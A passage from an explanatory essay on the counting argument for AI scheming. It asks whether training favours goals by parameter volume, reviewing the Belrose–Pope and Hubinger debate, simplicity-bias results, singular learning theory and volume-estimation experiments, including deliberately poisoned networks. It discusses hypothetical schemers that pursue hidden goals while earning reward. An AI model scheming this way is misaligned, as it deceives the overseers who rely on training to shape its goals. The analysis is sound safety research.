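A pretraining run on 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), in batches of 10 million, takes a million steps. At the settings above, this is 30 times 1/(ηλ), or 15 times if the learning rate falls steadily from 0.0003 to zero. That could be long enough to reach equilibrium within a basin if the unknown multiplier is small. It is long enough to cross between basins only if the barriers are lower than about 14 times the temperature, and that limit falls with the learning rate. The last quarter of the run adds only about one more multiple of 1/(ηλ), so late in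 training even the parameter lengths begin to lag behind their equilibrium values.

Single-pass training avoids one obstacle to equilibrium, because the noise doesn't vanish when the model keeps training on examples it hasn't had a chance to memorize. But a stationary distribution also requires a fixed task and a steady average loss. If developers change the data mixture during the run, the equilibrium changes too. If the average loss is still falling at a constant learning rate, the network hasn't reached equilibrium.

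An equilibrium reached in pretraining would also be for the wrong loss. The counting argument compares goals that earn equal reward, and most of the reward comes from post-training. So mixing among those goals would have to happen during post-training, or in a later stage that trains on the same kinds of task.

Post-training looks far too short to reach equilibrium. In the model of Kosson and colleagues, the typical size of a weight at equilibrium is √(η/(2λ)), which is about 0.04 for the pretraining settings above. If post-training then takes 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001, noise alone moves each weight by about 0.0001, or 0.3% of its typical size. Noise would need about 1.5 billion steps to move a weight by its full typical size. A hundred times more post-training would increase the random movement only tenfold, to about 3%.

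A consistent slope has much more effect because its contributions add up rather than cancel. Over the same 10,000 steps, it could move a weight by as much as 0.01, a quarter of the weight's typical size. In a run like this, the starting point and the slope would influence the outcome far more than random exploration would.

Small movements might still change a goal. A pretrained model may already represent many goals, and switching between two of them might require only a slight change in a few weights. Noise could then move a model back and forth among nearby goals, such as making paperclips and making staples, long before it could move the model from scheming to an entirely different way of earning reward. That would depend on whether the noise has any component along the path between the nearby goals and how high the barriers between them are.

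## Which solutions occupy the most parameter space?

A function that a network can build from a few parts usually occupies far more parameter space than one that needs many parts. The evidence for this is good in small networks and weaker in large ones. But complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones, so as a group they may still occupy a lot of space. A 2024 dispute over counting arguments was mainly about how to weigh these two points.

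### Would networks ever generalize?

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) applied the strict counting argument's reasoning to whether trained networks overfit, a question whose answer we already know. A network *overfits* if it gets its training examples right but does badly on new ones. To do well on new examples, a network must compute a fairly specific function, whereas an overfitting network can do almost anything on them. By this reasoning, there are "more" overfitting networks, so training should nearly always produce one.

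Their example is a network that learned to add pairs of numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, so there are about 10^430,100,828 possible functions. The network trained on 992 problems, and about 10^430,096,561 functions get all of those right. The share of these that also solve more than half of the other problems was too small for Belrose and Pope's software to compute. A binomial estimate is roughly one in 10^185,000,000, yet networks trained on this task do solve new problems.

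Networks can compute functions that generalize badly. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues *poisoned* networks by adding a term to the loss that rewarded wrong answers on held-out examples. These networks fit the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Many lay close to the path that SGD takes. In one case, SGD ended at a network with 98.5% test accuracy, while nearby poisoned networks scored below 53% on a task where guessing scores 50%.

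Belrose and Pope think the argument fails because it relies on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should assign every possible outcome the same probability unless we have a reason to favor one. The results depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If we divide them into "schemer" and "not a schemer", the rule gives scheming a 50% probability whatever the facts are. Belrose and Pope reject Carlsmith's hazy version of the argument for the same reason, and they put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1%.

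Evan Hubinger replied in the comments that they had counted the wrong things. A straight line through some data points is one function, but a learner can implement it in a huge number of ways, for example by adding parts that do nothing. Hubinger agreed that counting functions is never sound, but said the arguments for scheming he favors had always been about parameterizations, the parameter settings that produce a function.

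Belrose answered that the published argument is most naturally read as being about functions, and that versions about parameters, programs or circuits are much weaker. She thinks the correct version weights each parameter setting by its probability under the network's initialization distribution. She would not call that a counting argument, because it doesn't use the principle of indifference.

By this point Hubinger and Belrose agreed on a good deal. Hubinger conceded that researchers don't understand parameter space well enough to apply the argument to it effectively, and that he had no airtight case for deception. Belrose accepted that volume under the starting distribution is a well-defined quantity. It is easy to see why there would be more schemers than training saints when counting functions, but the same claim about parameters is empirical and could easily be false. Nobody in the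 exchange had measured this.

### How the extra functions cancel

Computer programs are easier to reason about than parameters, so we start with them. Suppose we choose each bit of a program by tossing a coin, and the machine ignores any bits after the program's end. A program with K meaningful bits then takes up 2^(−K) of all possible bit strings, because the leftover bits don't affect its behavior. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, uses this to explain why short programs are exponentially more common even when every bit string is equally likely.

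Suppose the training data are 1,000 yes-or-no answers, and a 100-bit rule gets them all right. The rule's share is 2^(−100). A program that memorizes the answers needs 1,000 bits to store them and M more to fix what it does on new inputs, ignoring the few instructions needed to look up a stored answer. Each such program has a share of 2^(−1,000−M), and there are 2^M of them, so their combined share is 2^(−1,000), whatever M is. The rule's share is 2^900 times larger. With only 50 training answers, the memorizing programs' combined share would be 2^50 times the rule's. Counting programs therefore predicts overfitting when data are scarce and generalization when they are plentiful, which is roughly what happens in practice.

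The same cancellation applies to goals. A commenter on the essay by Belrose and Pope imagined a program that contains the words "the goal is" and then reads the random bits that follow. The program doesn't have to specify a goal, so the total share of such schemers depends only on the length of their shared machinery, not on the number of possible goals. They occupy more space than training saints if that machinery takes fewer bits than a saint's machinery and specific goal together, so the comparison depends on simplicity.

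Another commenter, who doubted the counting argument, pointed to an experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They trained a network on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Moving the coin to a random place in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this. A vast number of strange rules would also have fit the new mix of episodes, but they would have been more complicated than "get the coin".

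### Why simple functions have more parameter settings

A small network shows a similar effect, although its parameters are not program bits. Suppose the network adds the outputs of ten units. Each unit outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, and then outputs a fixed height. We draw the ten heights and ten thresholds at random between −1 and 1, and call a parameter right if it is within 0.01 of its target. Each parameter has a 1% chance of being right.

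To produce a single step of height 0.5, the network needs one unit with the right height and threshold, and the other nine heights must be near zero. The other nine thresholds can be anything. These 11 conditions have a joint probability of 10^(−22), which rises to 10^(−21) because any of the ten units can produce the step. Producing ten different steps requires all 20 parameters to be right, which has a probability of 10^(−40). There are about 3.6 million ways to assign the steps to the units, which raises the probability to 3.6 × 10^(−34). The single step therefore has nearly 3 trillion times as much volume, before counting other ways to build it, such as splitting it between two units.

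Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argue that this is a general property of deep networks. The *parameter-function map* takes each setting of the parameters to the function that the network then computes. If we draw the parameters at random, the probability P(f) of getting a function f is its parameter volume. For maps of this kind, they use a bound that Dingle and colleagues derived from algorithmic information theory, similar to an older theorem by Leonid Levin:

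P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) approximates the *Kolmogorov complexity* of f, which is the length of the shortest program that computes it. The constants a and b depend on the map but not on f. If a is 1, then 20 more bits of complexity reduce the highest possible probability by a factor of about a million.

The bound applies only if the map itself has a short description and many inputs lead to the same output. It is only an upper limit, so complex functions must be rare, but a simple function may be rare too. It also doesn't establish that a map is biased. For example, a map that gave each of the 2^128 yes-or-no functions of seven binary inputs the same probability, 2^(−128), would satisfy the bound with a = 1 and b = 0. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers have to use a substitute, such as how well a compression algorithm shrinks a list of the function's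 outputs.

Finding out whether real networks are biased therefore requires experiments. Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output, which can express almost all of the 2^128 possible functions. They drew up to 10 billion random settings of its parameters and counted how often each function appeared. All the common functions had low complexity. The frequencies closely followed a *Zipf law*, in which the r-th most common function has probability 1/(88.7r), a formula with no adjustable constants. Changing the distribution of the parameters had little effect on the rank-frequency curve.

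If the law holds for every function, the most common one is about 10^39 times as likely as the rarest. Most of that range is an extrapolation, because only about ten of those 39 orders of magnitude can be measured directly with 10 billion samples.

Under the Zipf law, the 2^64 most common functions together have half of the probability, and the other half is spread over all the rest, nearly all of which are complex. So although a single simple function has vastly more volume than a complex one, complex functions as a group have as much volume as the simple ones.

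Training data rule out most of that group. If the outputs of complex functions are like coin tosses, only one in 2^64 of these functions matches 64 given answers, which cuts their combined share from a half to about 3 × 10^(−20). A simple function that matches the answers and has a probability of one in a million is then about 40 trillion times as likely as all the matching complex functions together. But training data can't separate goals that lead to the same answers on every training example. For those goals, the volume of the whole group matters, including its rare members.

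To test a more realistic network, Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled random parameters for a four-layer image network and recorded how it labeled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The more probable labelings were again simpler, as measured by how often small changes to an image flip its label. For larger networks, they estimated probabilities with a *Gaussian process*, a mathematical description of what very wide random networks compute. Belrose recommended the same tool to Hubinger as a realistic measure for a counting argument. Hubinger welcomed the idea but warned that such low-level properties are hard to connect to something like deception.

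In the seven-input experiment, several measures of complexity, including the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, gave broadly similar results but disagreed in detail. None was designed to compare goals. Carlsmith notes that Hubinger uses "simplicity" to mean the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm that a network's weights implement, which is harder to measure than any of these. Louis (2024) distinguishes the claim that random networks favor simple functions from the claim that SGD finds functions in proportion to their volume. The experiments above support only the first claim.

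### The learning coefficient

In the ten-unit network, halving the tolerance for each parameter cuts the volume of the single step by a factor of 2^11 and the volume of the ten-step function by 2^20. The exponent therefore tells us how tightly a function constrains the parameters. *Singular learning theory*, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian models with many redundant parameters, uses a similar exponent. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters around a solution whose loss is at most ε higher than the solution's. As ε goes to zero,

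V(ε) ≈ cε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the *learning coefficient*. (In some cases, the formula also has a power of ln(1/ε), which matters less.) A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly, so the solution has more room at small tolerances.

In a valley where the loss rises quadratically in D directions, the permitted distance along each one is proportional to √ε, so each direction adds 1/2 to λ, for a total of D/2. A direction in which the loss doesn't change adds nothing, and one in which it rises as the fourth power of the distance adds 1/4. The valleys θ²/2 and θ⁴/4 compared earlier therefore have λ = 1/2 and λ = 1/4.

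To get the probability that a Bayesian gives to a region after n training examples, we add up exp(−n × loss) over the region. A thin shell of parameters with excess loss ε has a volume of λcε^(λ−1)dε, so the sum is

exp(−nL) × ∫ exp(−nε) λcε^(λ−1) dε = exp(−nL) × cΓ(λ+1) × n^(−λ)

where L is the average loss of the solution and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. For large n, people usually drop the constants and write the weight as exp(−nL) · n^(−λ).

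Suppose two solutions have the same loss, one with λ = 50 and the other with λ = 60, and n is one million. The solution with λ = 50 then has (10^6)^10, or 10^60, times as much weight. But if the solution with λ = 60 has a loss lower by 10 × ln(10^6)/10^6, or about 0.00014 per example, the two are equally likely. In a Gibbs distribution, 1/T takes the place of n. At T = 0.001, the same difference in λ produces a factor of 10^30, and a loss advantage of about 0.069 cancels it.

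The constants can matter more than this suggests. Even if c is the same for both solutions, the gamma functions differ by a factor of about 3 × 10^17 in favor of λ = 60, which reduces the ratio from 10^60 to about 4 × 10^42. If c also differs by a factor of two along each of 100 directions, the ratio changes by another factor of about 10^30, in either direction. The exponent determines which solution occupies more space only when n is large enough to outweigh these factors, and a network with millions of parameters may need far more data than this example for that to happen.

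The learning coefficient also depends on the architecture. A reply to the post *My criticism of singular learning theory* explains that λ measures how hard it is to represent a function with a particular model's parameters, while Kolmogorov complexity is about programs on a general-purpose machine. The same function could therefore have a low λ in one kind of network and a high λ in another.

### Measuring the volume around a trained network

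Belrose later worked on measuring these volumes directly. Random sampling can't measure them in a large network, because no feasible number of samples would produce the trained network's behavior, so Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from the trained network and work outward.

They choose a random direction in parameter space and use a binary search to find how far the parameters can move in that direction before the network's behavior changes too much. They mostly measure this change by the average KL divergence between the outputs of the original and altered networks, with a limit of 0.01 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The neighborhood is the set of all points reached in this way, and the local volume is its size. If the distance in direction u is r(u) and there are N parameters, the volume is proportional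 to the average of r(u)^N over all directions.

That power makes the average very hard to estimate. With a million parameters, a direction in which the neighborhood extends 1% farther contributes about 10^4,300 times as much, so the directions with the greatest extent determine the average, and a random sample almost always misses them. For example, in a 1,000-dimensional ellipsoid with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 10 along the other half, the distance from the center to the edge is about 1.41 in nearly every random direction. A sphere with the same volume would have a radius of 3.16, so a volume estimate based on random directions would be too low by about 350 orders of magnitude.

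Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by sampling more often in directions where the loss is flat, which they identify from the running average of squared gradients that Adam already keeps. They then correct the formula for the uneven sampling. The method is very unlikely to overestimate the volume by much (the chance that it does so by a factor of 10^m is at most 10^(−m)), so they can treat any method that gives a higher number as more accurate. Sampling with the full matrix of curvatures should have worked well but hardly improved on random directions. Using only the matrix's diagonal did much better, and they aren't sure why.

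Some neighborhoods have infinite volume under the ordinary measure. In a set of handwritten digits, for instance, some pixels are never used, so the weights attached to them can take any value. Scherlis and Belrose therefore weight each point by the distribution of the network's starting parameters, so the local volume is the probability that a random initialization would land in the neighborhood.

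For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, Scherlis and Belrose estimate this probability at one in 10^(3.6 × 10^8). This corresponds to a description length of about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per parameter. That is surprisingly high, because language models usually behave almost the same when each parameter is stored in 16 bits. Either the trained parameters lie far out in the tails of the starting distribution, so describing them takes more bits, or the true volume is much larger than the estimate. Scherlis and Belrose acknowledge that it is still unclear how accurate their estimates are.

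The estimated volume fell throughout Pythia's training, quickly at first and then more smoothly. This fits the idea that a network needs a longer description as it learns more. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the limit on the change in behavior, the volume scaled with an exponent of N/2, as expected if the KL divergence curves upward in every direction. Other researchers' estimates of λ for training loss are always lower than N/2. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that KL divergence leaves fewer flat directions than training loss does, or that the starting distribution cuts the flat directions off.

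Their most relevant experiment for the counting argument compares a normal network with a "poisoned" one, whose training included a term that rewarded mistakes on a held-out set. They trained both on CIFAR-10, using a 3.4-million-parameter version of the image network ConvNeXt. For much of training, the poisoned network had the larger local volume, probably because the extra term was slowing its learning. Its volume fell below the normal network's at around 30,000 steps, when the loss on the held-out set and the loss on other new images also diverged strongly. The poisoned network ended with a smaller volume under both sampling methods. The difference also appeared when they measured behavior only on ordinary training images, on which the two networks performed equally well.

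So a network that generalized badly took up less volume than one that generalized well. This agrees with the bias toward simple functions, but it compares the volume around individual networks, not the total volume of each kind. If each bad network had 10^(−1,000) times the local volume of the good one, but there were 10^2,000 separate bad neighborhoods, the bad ones would still have more total volume. Poisoning also forces a network to memorize a set of wrong answers, which requires extra information. A schemer would not need to memorize such answers, so its volume could be larger or smaller than a training saint's.

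### From volume to probability

These volumes predict the outcome of training only if training favors larger regions. Scherlis and Belrose distinguish several versions of that hypothesis. In the strong version, training samples from the Bayesian posterior, so the probability of a set of parameters depends only on its loss and the starting distribution. They think this is probably false for real networks. The strong version would hold for Welling and Teh's method of adding noise, but only after an unrealistically long time.

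Plain gradient descent violates the strong version even inside a single valley. Suppose many runs start with the same spread in every direction, in a valley with curvature 1 along one axis and 9 along the other. After one unit of time, the spread has fallen to 37% of its starting value along the flatter axis and to 0.012% along the sharper one. The ratio between the two spreads is then about 3,000 to 1, whereas in a Gibbs distribution it would be 3 to 1.

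The *basin volume hypothesis* allows for this. It applies only to the choice between regions, and it makes the total probability that training ends in a low-loss region proportional to the volume of the neighborhood around it. How the probability is distributed inside the region no longer matters. Scherlis and Belrose find this version reasonable, along with a looser one. For any two regions A and B, they split the odds into two factors:

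P(A)/P(B) = (volume of A / volume of B) × (average density in A / average density in B)

The density is the probability per unit of starting volume, so the second factor covers every influence on the outcome of training other than volume. In the looser version, volume only has to be the larger influence. If A has 10^1,000 times the volume of B, and training disfavors A by a factor of 10^300 for other reasons, A is still 10^700 times as likely as B.

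They suggest testing this by estimating how many starting points lead to each kind of trained network. Those counts would give the probability of each outcome almost exactly, regardless of the local volumes. They haven't made these estimates yet, and describe their results so far as broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis.

### Whose volume?

The main objection to all of these measurements is that volume depends on how we write the parameters. Laurent Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that rescaling a network's parameters can turn a flat minimum into a sharp one without changing the function, and Valle Pérez and colleagues accept that any definition of flatness must account for this. The same is true of volume. Suppose a network has one weight w between 0 and 1 and pursues goal A if w is below 0.1 and goal B otherwise. If we draw w uniformly, A has 10% of the volume. If we instead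 write w as u³ and draw u uniformly, A has 46%, although the network can still compute the same functions.

For a particular training run, though, the choice between w and u isn't arbitrary, because the code specifies which one SGD updates and which distribution the starting value is drawn from. That distribution determines the probability of drawing a given network, so we can calculate that probability without the principle of indifference.

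However, one training run can involve more than one measure. Weight decay adds (k/2) × (sum of squared parameters) to the loss, where k is its strength. In a Gibbs distribution at temperature T, this weights ordinary volume by a Gaussian with variance T/k, which is 2 when T = 0.001 and k = 0.0005. The distribution of starting weights gives another measure, which is usually much narrower, with a typical variance of 0.001 in a layer with 1,000 inputs.

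The two measures can give very different relative volumes. Suppose two regions have the same shape in a network with a million parameters, one centered on weights of the typical starting size and the other on weights 10% larger. Under the starting distribution, the region with smaller weights has about 10^45,600 times the volume of the other. Under the weight-decay measure, the factor is only about 10^23. Arguments that rely on equilibrium have to use the weight-decay measure, while arguments that training resembles random sampling of initial networks have to use the starting distribution. Evidence about volume under one measure may not hold under the other.

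Scherlis and Belrose suggest that adaptive optimizers such as Adam partly undo the bias toward simple functions. They compare these optimizers to *natural gradient descent*, which chooses its steps by how much the network's outputs change rather than how far its parameters move. If a simple function has more volume only because many parameter settings produce it, an optimizer that in effect moves through the space of functions would favor it less. They offer this as a possible reason why networks trained with Adam often generalize worse than those trained with SGD. If they are right, parameter volume may be a poorer guide to what language models learn, since developers usually train them with Adam.

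### Parameter volume as program length

Even with a fixed measure, we rarely know the volume of the networks that pursue a particular goal. People usually judge that one goal is simpler to describe than another, but they need a further argument to show that networks pursuing the simpler goal occupy more volume. Bushnaq has gone furthest in trying to supply that argument.

He considers a Bayesian learner that starts with a uniform distribution over a network's parameters and predicts a series of yes-or-no labels. Take any setting w* of the parameters as a reference. Let C be −log₂ of the share of parameter space in which the network's predictions match those of w* to within ε bits on every possible input. Then over N examples,

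total error of the learner ≤ C + Nε + total error of w*

A fraction 2^(−C) of the learner's starting distribution predicts about as well as w*, so the learner assigns the data at least 2^(−C−Nε) times the probability that w* does. Taking logarithms gives the bound. If C is 1,000 bits, then over a million examples the learner's average loss exceeds that of w* by at most 0.001 + ε bits per example.

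A nearly identical bound holds for learners that choose among programs, with the length of the shortest suitable program in place of C. Parameter volume therefore plays the same role for networks that program length plays for these learners. Unlike the standard results of singular learning theory, the bound doesn't assume that new inputs resemble the training data.

In singular learning theory, when ε is small, the description length of a solution is approximately λ × log₂(1/ε), where λ is the learning coefficient. For the two solutions in the earlier example, with ε equal to one in a million, this gives 997 bits for λ = 50 and 1,196 bits for λ = 60. The difference of 199 bits corresponds to the same factor of 10^60.

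However, C and λ measure different neighborhoods. The usual λ depends on the average loss over the training data, so its neighborhood may include networks that behave very differently on other inputs, whereas C requires agreement on every possible input. If a training saint and a schemer give the same answers throughout training, both may belong to one low-loss neighborhood with a single λ, and we then can't use λ to determine which has more volume. We would need C, or something like it, for each.

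Nobody yet has a practical way to measure C in a large network. Bushnaq guesses that it would tend to be smaller than the description length that λ gives, but this can't happen if the reference predicts the data perfectly. In that case, every network that matches the reference on all inputs also has low average loss, so the neighborhood of matching networks is part of the low-loss neighborhood.

The similarity between the two bounds also doesn't show that short programs have large parameter volumes. That would require a network that can run any short program using the same number of extra bits. Bushnaq thinks this doesn't hold for networks in general, because his definition of a network is broad enough to include families of polynomials, and a random polynomial behaves little like a random program. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a dialogue about the same idea, he requires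 that the network can roughly imitate a general-purpose computer with limited time and memory.

Language models that write out their reasoning step by step can do this in principle, and Bushnaq at first expected that to be enough, but he has not been able to prove it. When a program leaves some of a network's parameters unused, those parameters must have no harmful effect at any value. His constructions achieve this only by increasing the number of bits of parameter volume each program needs, in proportion to its length. If a K-bit program needs 1.5K bits, for example, a program 20 bits shorter than another has a 30-bit advantage in volume, so it occupies about a billion times more parameter space instead of about a million times more.

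## Does training select by volume even without equilibrium?

In small classifiers, training selects approximately by volume, even in runs much too short to reach equilibrium. Runs from random starting points find functions with more parameter volume far more often. Volume predicts these frequencies well when they differ by many orders of magnitude but poorly when they are close, and SGD has some biases that volume doesn't explain. It is also unclear how much of this applies to post-training, where every run starts from the same pretrained network.

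### Basins and the low-loss regions inside them

Training usually starts from randomly drawn parameters. Even if SGD had no noise and only followed the gradient downhill, different starting points would lead to different solutions. More runs would reach the solutions whose basins cover more of the starting distribution, even though no run moved between basins.

But a large basin can contain a small low-loss region. Suppose a parameter starts at a random point between 0 and 10, and a ridge at 8 separates two valleys. Starts below 8 lead to valley A, where only a stretch of width 0.1 fits the data, and starts above 8 lead to valley B, where a stretch of width 0.4 fits. Moving downhill from the start therefore ends in A 80% of the time. Drawing parameters at random and keeping only those that fit gives B 80% of the time, and so does a Gibbs distribution if the loss is equally low throughout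 both stretches.

So training can select by volume without equilibrium only if basins and low-loss regions have similar relative sizes. One reason to expect this is that training doesn't change a parameter that has no effect on the loss, so the parameter's whole starting range adds to the size of both the basin and the low-loss region.

In the simplest models, gradient descent and random sampling agree exactly. One such model outputs w₁ + w₂ on its only training example, where the right answer is 1, and both weights start as independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The gradient is the same for both weights, so gradient descent brings their sum to 1 without changing their difference. Random sampling draws weights from the same distribution and keeps only the pairs whose sum is very close to 1. The sum and the difference are independent, so this selection doesn't change the distribution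 of the difference either. If the model's behavior on new inputs depends on the difference, any given behavior is equally likely under both methods.

Very wide networks resemble this model, because each weight needs to change only slightly for the network to fit the data. In narrower networks the slope can change a lot during training, so the relative sizes of the basins may differ from those of the low-loss regions, as in the two valleys.

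### Counting where training runs end

Scherlis and Belrose suggested estimating how many starting points lead to each kind of trained network. This is feasible for small classifiers, and Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues had already done something close to it in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They reduced each task to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a handwritten digit is even. They treated two networks as the same function if they gave the same answers on a small test set, usually of 100 images. With 100 images, there are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible functions that fit the training data.

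For each run they drew new starting parameters, trained the network until it first got every training image right, and recorded its answers on the test images. They did between 10,000 and a million runs per experiment. The share of runs that end at a given function is an estimate of the size of its basin.

Mingard and colleagues compared this share with the function's Bayesian probability, which is the probability that a randomly drawn network computes the function, given that the network gets all the training images right. Almost no randomly drawn network would get all 10,000 training images right, so they instead drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, which approximates very wide networks.

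In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to classify MNIST digits. For the functions that came up most often, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. That is a small difference, because the average probability of a function that fits the training data is about 10^(−30). The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods.

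The experiment also bears on the counting argument. More than half of the functions that fit the training data misclassify between 47 and 53 of the 100 test images, and only about one in 10^25 misclassifies three or fewer. Yet networks trained by SGD had an average error of 1.88%, and samples from the Gaussian process had an average error of 1.61%. Each accurate function has so much more volume that together they outweigh the others, despite being so few.

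Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a recurrent network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, and a network trained on a small set of radar measurements. The agreement also held for Adam and three other variants of SGD. It was looser in the experiments that used cross-entropy loss, which penalizes a network for giving the right answer a low probability. This may be because the Bayesian calculation needed a further approximation.

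Training stopped as soon as a network fit the data, so equilibration can't explain the agreement. In another experiment, training continued for 64 more passes through the data with the Adagrad optimizer, and the agreement was much the same. This is good evidence that random starting points alone can produce an approximate preference for volume.

Adding max-pooling, a standard layer that keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of an image, made the most likely function with one error more probable under both methods. The methods still differ in some ways. Changing the batch size affected the results of training with Adam, though changing the learning rate could compensate for it, while the Bayesian probability doesn't depend on either setting. Mingard and colleagues call such effects second order.

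An error of a factor of ten can still matter when the question is which of two goals a model will have, because it turns even odds between two functions of equal volume into 10 to 1. In the main experiment, 2.3% of the SGD runs ended at functions that never appeared in a million Bayesian samples, which would matter to a developer worried about a rare but dangerous outcome. Sampling also can't measure the probability of functions that appear less than about once in a million runs, so Mingard and colleagues could only conjecture that SGD avoids inaccurate functions as strongly as the Bayesian probability predicts.

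Agreement isn't guaranteed even in very wide networks, where we would most expect it. Mingard and colleagues compared SGD with the *neural tangent kernel*, which describes gradient descent in an infinitely wide network with infinitely small steps. Ten million samples from the kernel missed functions that SGD found about a third of the time. They hadn't explained this, but suggested that the tiny steps might be responsible.

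### Guessing until a network fits

With very few training examples, researchers can measure volume directly instead of relying on a Gaussian process. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) drew every parameter at random between −1 and 1, and redrew them all until the network classified every training example correctly. This *guess-and-check* method does not use gradients, so only volume makes one solution more likely than another.

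Chiang and colleagues used LeNet, a small convolutional network, to distinguish two classes of image after training on 2 to 32 examples. Guess-and-check becomes impractical with many more examples, because labeling 32 images by coin toss would get them all right only about once in 4 billion attempts, and each extra image doubles that number. LeNet has more than 10,000 parameters, enough to classify the training images correctly and 10,000 test images incorrectly. Even so, Chiang and colleagues found that guess-and-check networks did about as well on test images as networks trained by SGD. They proposed that good solutions occupy more volume and that the optimizer matters much less.

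However, Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar loss. Two networks can both classify every training image correctly, but the one that does so by a wider margin has a lower loss. In slides for a talk on this work, they acknowledge that SGD does much better than guessing when losses aren't matched, because most networks found by guessing have a higher loss.

Another problem was that the starting weights, between −1 and 1, were unusually large, as Peleg and Hein (2024) point out in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. Large weights produce large outputs, so once a network classifies every example correctly, the loss and its gradients are already tiny and SGD practically stops. This doesn't affect guess-and-check, because scaling up all the weights in a layer doesn't change which class a network like this chooses.

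Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 LeNets to distinguish the digits 0 and 7, using 16 examples. With large starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% on test images and guess-and-check averaged 82.8%. With ordinary starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess-and-check hardly changed.

Peleg and Hein also tested SGD networks after a single pass of training, when their losses were similar to those of the guess-and-check networks. The SGD networks still did better on test images, which suggests that SGD's advantage doesn't come only from reaching a lower loss. If it did, the previous result would be compatible with a preference for volume at equal loss. When they started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found, it improved nearly all of them, although these networks already classified every training example correctly.

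Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the network to separate the optimizer's contribution from the architecture's. Making the network wider improved SGD but barely affected guess-and-check. The probability that a random network fits the training data also stayed about the same. The benefit of width therefore comes from SGD. Adding layers made guess-and-check worse, and either worsened SGD or left it unchanged. They attribute that effect to the architecture, since it appears even without an optimizer.

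Other work suggests that the effect of depth depends on the task. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that in matrix factorization, where a model represents one matrix as a product of several others, guess-and-check generalizes worse as the model gets wider and better as it gets deeper. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, also found that depth helped in a small network that separates points on a spiral. Among settings with no training errors, those with the most volume had very high test accuracy, and this accuracy rose with the number of layers.

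### The amount of training data

Mingard and colleagues mostly used 10,000 training images, while Peleg and Hein used a few dozen at most, which may explain much of their disagreement. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested this explanation in networks whose weights can only be −1 or 1. The volume of a set of these networks is the number of weight settings it contains.

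They estimated these numbers with the *Wang–Landau algorithm*, a method from statistical physics. The algorithm walks at random through the weight settings, flipping a few weights at a time. It keeps a running estimate g of how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. If a move would lead to a combination with a higher estimate g′, the algorithm accepts it with probability g/g′. Otherwise it always accepts. After each step it raises the estimate for the combination it is in, which makes returning there less likely. Once the walk has visited every combination about equally often, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true numbers, and the algorithm refines them by repeating the process with smaller increases.

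Pakman and colleagues trained three architectures, with 76,000 to 152,000 parameters, on 30, 300 or 600 images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. Nearly all parameter settings that classified every training image correctly had test accuracies close to a single value, so a setting sampled at random from them would almost always have about that accuracy. Gradient-based training reached higher test accuracy, but its advantage generally shrank as the training set grew.

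This fits the earlier calculation with computer programs. With more data, fewer bad solutions survive, and volume alone becomes a better guide.

However, if the training data can't separate two goals, even a very large dataset contains no examples that favor one over the other. The choice between them may therefore resemble the small-data experiments, in which the optimizer mattered most. Nobody has tested this directly, but this possibility is a reason not to assume that the agreement found with 10,000 images extends to goals.

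Pakman and colleagues also object to explaining generalization by volume alone, because whether a network generalizes well depends on the test used. For instance, we can't say whether a model that goes for Carlsmith's gold cupcakes has generalized badly until we decide what it ought to do. Pakman and colleagues regard a bias toward simple functions as the more basic explanation.

Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated volumes by simulating networks as if they were systems of moving particles. At low training loss, the networks with the most volume often generalized as well as networks trained by carefully tuned SGD, or better. Yang and colleagues call this the *high-entropy advantage*, where entropy means the logarithm of the volume. In one of their examples, the advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

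If the networks with the most volume generalize better than trained ones, training isn't sampling purely by volume. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) shows a clearer difference between the two. It compares networks sampled from high-volume regions with networks trained by AdamW on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Both generalized well, but after also memorizing some new, noisy data, the sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the trained ones fell to about 75%.

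If AdamW had selected by volume among networks that solve the task, the two groups should have reacted alike to the new data. The sampled networks' weight matrices also contained more independent patterns, both before and after the noisy data. Ordinary test accuracy didn't reveal this difference. A comparison of SGD and Bayesian sampling based only on test answers, such as the one by Mingard and colleagues, could miss similar differences.

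### Stopping at an earlier solution

Training can also reach another solution first and so miss the one that loss and volume together favor. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied a model small enough to calculate the loss and learning coefficient of several solutions exactly. The model compresses six numbers, only one of which is nonzero at a time, into two, and is trained to reconstruct the original six.

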